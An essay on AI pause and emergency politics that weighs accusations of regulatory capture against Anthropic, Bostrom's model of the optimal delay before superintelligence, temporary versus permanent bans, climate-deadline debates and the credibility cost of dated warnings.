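Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing it through "fear-mongering", as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported. He repeated the charge after Amodei's September essay, arguing in a post quoted by Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and can slow down whenever they like. If they insisted on new regulation first, he would see that as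 a bid for capture.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb and a start-up can't, and that the likely evaluators have links to Anthropic's investors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes much the same complaint about the November principles.

Amodei's proposed law partly addresses the first point, because it would cover only frontier companies. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the law, a subject the September essay left out. Neither provision would make the evaluators independent.

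Sacks is right that a voluntary slowdown needs no new law, but a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. He makes a similar argument about countries in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, predicting that China would race ahead if American developers paused.

The charge of capture is a good reason not to let a company decide when the emergency begins and ends, but it doesn't show that the danger is distant, because a company can profit from a true warning. Anthropic says it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. Amodei would let a qualified government agency set the thresholds and extend the waiting period.

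For now, each party asks another to act. The employees' letter appeals to the federal government. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers who had led the passage of AI safety laws cited urgency and called on the companies to slow down together. Sacks tells the two leading companies to do it themselves.

### What delay costs

Delay can also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day while the world waits for technology that might save them.

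In his model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, everybody becomes as safe as a healthy 20-year-old is now, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, which has probability p, everybody dies. Launching it at once is then better than never launching it if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any p below about 97 per cent.

Waiting can be better than either if safety work reduces p. Suppose p is 20 per cent and each year of work removes a tenth of it. The first year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people die in that year, and they would have had an 80 per cent chance of the long life, so waiting costs about two points as well. The best delay is only eight months. Bostrom's results for other cases include these:

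| Share of the risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In a fuller version of Bostrom's model, safety work is most productive just after developers have a finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and being ready to pause, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment. Safety tests improve the result in all eight of his scenarios because developers can launch sooner if the tests go well and wait longer if they don't.

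The model's short delays depend heavily on counting only people alive now. If the loss of all later generations counts too, the main harm from waiting becomes the risk of some other existential catastrophe in the meantime, rather than ordinary deaths, which humanity outlives. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year (an invented figure), it is worth waiting until p falls to about 1 per cent, when another year's work would remove only 0.1 percentage points. If p starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, that takes about 29 years instead of eight months.

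Critics add that the model misrepresents even the people it counts. Most of them care whether humanity survives, yet the model would treat extinction as no loss if it came after everyone now alive had died happy. Bostrom defends the exercise as working out what follows from one moral view. He leaves the other view for later work and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. (His earlier estimate that a small cut in risk would justify millions of years of delay did count future generations.)

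### Keeping an option open

Urgency can make a permanent measure look like the only alternative to doing nothing. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a new technology would cause a catastrophe. A permanent worldwide ban would prevent it, but would forfeit 30 units of benefits whether or not the danger was real. A year of research would show whether the danger is real, but if it is, there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe during that year. A temporary ban would prevent a catastrophe during the year, but would forfeit 5 units of benefits.

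| Choice | Expected loss if a catastrophe costs 100 | If it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never ban | 40 | 400 |
| Ban permanently now | 30 | 30 |
| Do the research, then decide | 14.8 | 50.8 |
| Ban for a year, do the research, then decide | 17 | 17 |

Someone who considers only the first two choices will ban the technology permanently. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, it is much better to wait for the research, which has a 60 per cent chance of showing that no ban is needed. If the loss would be 1,000, waiting without protection is worse than a permanent ban, but the temporary ban is better than both.

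Waiting is therefore better than irreversible action when the action may prove unnecessary, useful information will arrive in time, and the danger during the wait is small or people can hold it off. Waiting has no benefit if the research would settle nothing. A temporary measure can also become permanent, as Bostrom warns a pause in AI might. In the example, the temporary ban is still better than the permanent one unless it has more than a 72 per cent chance of staying in force after the research has cleared the technology.

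The same reasoning applies to those who want to go faster. They also argue from a deadline when they warn that China will build superintelligence first, and launching one may be as irreversible as any ban.

### Emergency politics

Climate researchers have argued about deadlines for longer. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, reported that keeping warming to 1.5 °C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030. Many campaigners took this to mean the world had twelve years to prevent disaster.

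In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama and colleagues (2019) wanted the IPCC to openly challenge the idea of a fixed deadline for climate action. Each fraction of a degree of warming does more damage, so there is no date after which action becomes pointless. They feared that a deadline could make drastic measures seem unavoidable as it approached, and damage trust once it had passed.

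Mike Hulme, a geographer who co-wrote the paper, made a broader objection in *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* (2019). He argued that declaring an emergency puts one goal above all others, including reducing poverty, and discourages debate about how to reach it. On this view, a declaration leads people to consider fewer goals and fewer ways to reach them, which is a separate problem from the risk of a power grab that worries Cremer and Kemp.

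The point about gradual damage doesn't apply to extinction, because people either prevent it or don't. But it is usually much less certain when an existential threat will arrive than when emissions must be cut, so a fixed deadline is no easier to defend for existential threats than for emissions cuts.

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that governments use claims of emergency to persuade citizens to stop deliberating. She holds that people can deliberate and still act quickly, because they can do much of the thinking beforehand. People trained in CPR, for example, can start it within seconds because others worked out the steps and taught them. Her other examples are mutual-aid agreements among Canadian communities, Switzerland's fallout shelters, and the US constitutional rule that only Congress can declare war.

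The first three prepare a response to a known danger, as the surgeons' checklists did, so they may be little help with an unfamiliar one. The rule about war settles only who decides, so people can prepare a similar rule for almost any threat, and the July letter asks for something like it. Such a rule works only if the decision-makers can meet in time, and Scarry's main complaint about nuclear weapons is that they let a president bypass Congress.

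### The victims of a late alarm

Declaring an emergency too late can also lead to deaths. Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014, but the World Health Organization didn't declare an international emergency until 8 August. Fewer than 1,000 people had died by then, and more than 11,000 had died by the end of the epidemic. An independent panel reviewing the organisation's response found the delay unjustifiable. Nobody knows how many people an earlier declaration would have saved, but officials who wait for certainty about a fast-growing threat may not get it until responding has become much harder.

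Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares legislatures to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another of his kind. If AI progresses as fast as Amodei expects, an ordinary legislative debate could end too late for the decision to matter. That is a good argument for giving someone emergency powers in advance, and also for making those powers expire unless the legislature renews them, so that a false alarm does less lasting harm.

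### When the date passes

The more confident people are in a dated warning, the more credibility they lose when it fails. Suppose a campaigner gives a disaster a 90 per cent chance by 2030, sceptics give it 10 per cent, and the public thinks the two estimates equally likely to be correct. If 2030 passes safely, the public should think the campaigner's estimate only 10 per cent likely to have been correct. If she had said 30 per cent, that figure would be 44 per cent.

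Bostrom says one way a campaign for a pause could backfire is that people ignore the call, see no catastrophe and then dismiss later warnings. A pause that came too early could also lead people to dismiss later warnings. *Tech Trenches* already treats Anthropic's statements as the latest in a series of alarms since 2019.

The track record of extinction warnings is bound to look bad, because nobody would survive to count a correct one and successful prevention can look like a false alarm. Failed predictions are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they seem, though they still count against a forecaster who was confident about the date.

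Warnings tied to a condition hold up better than warnings tied to a date. If someone says that developers should stop if a model passes a particular test of deception, they aren't proved wrong when a year ends and no model has passed. Amodei's capability thresholds are such conditions, but he proposes no values for them, so nobody can yet say what would trigger a halt.
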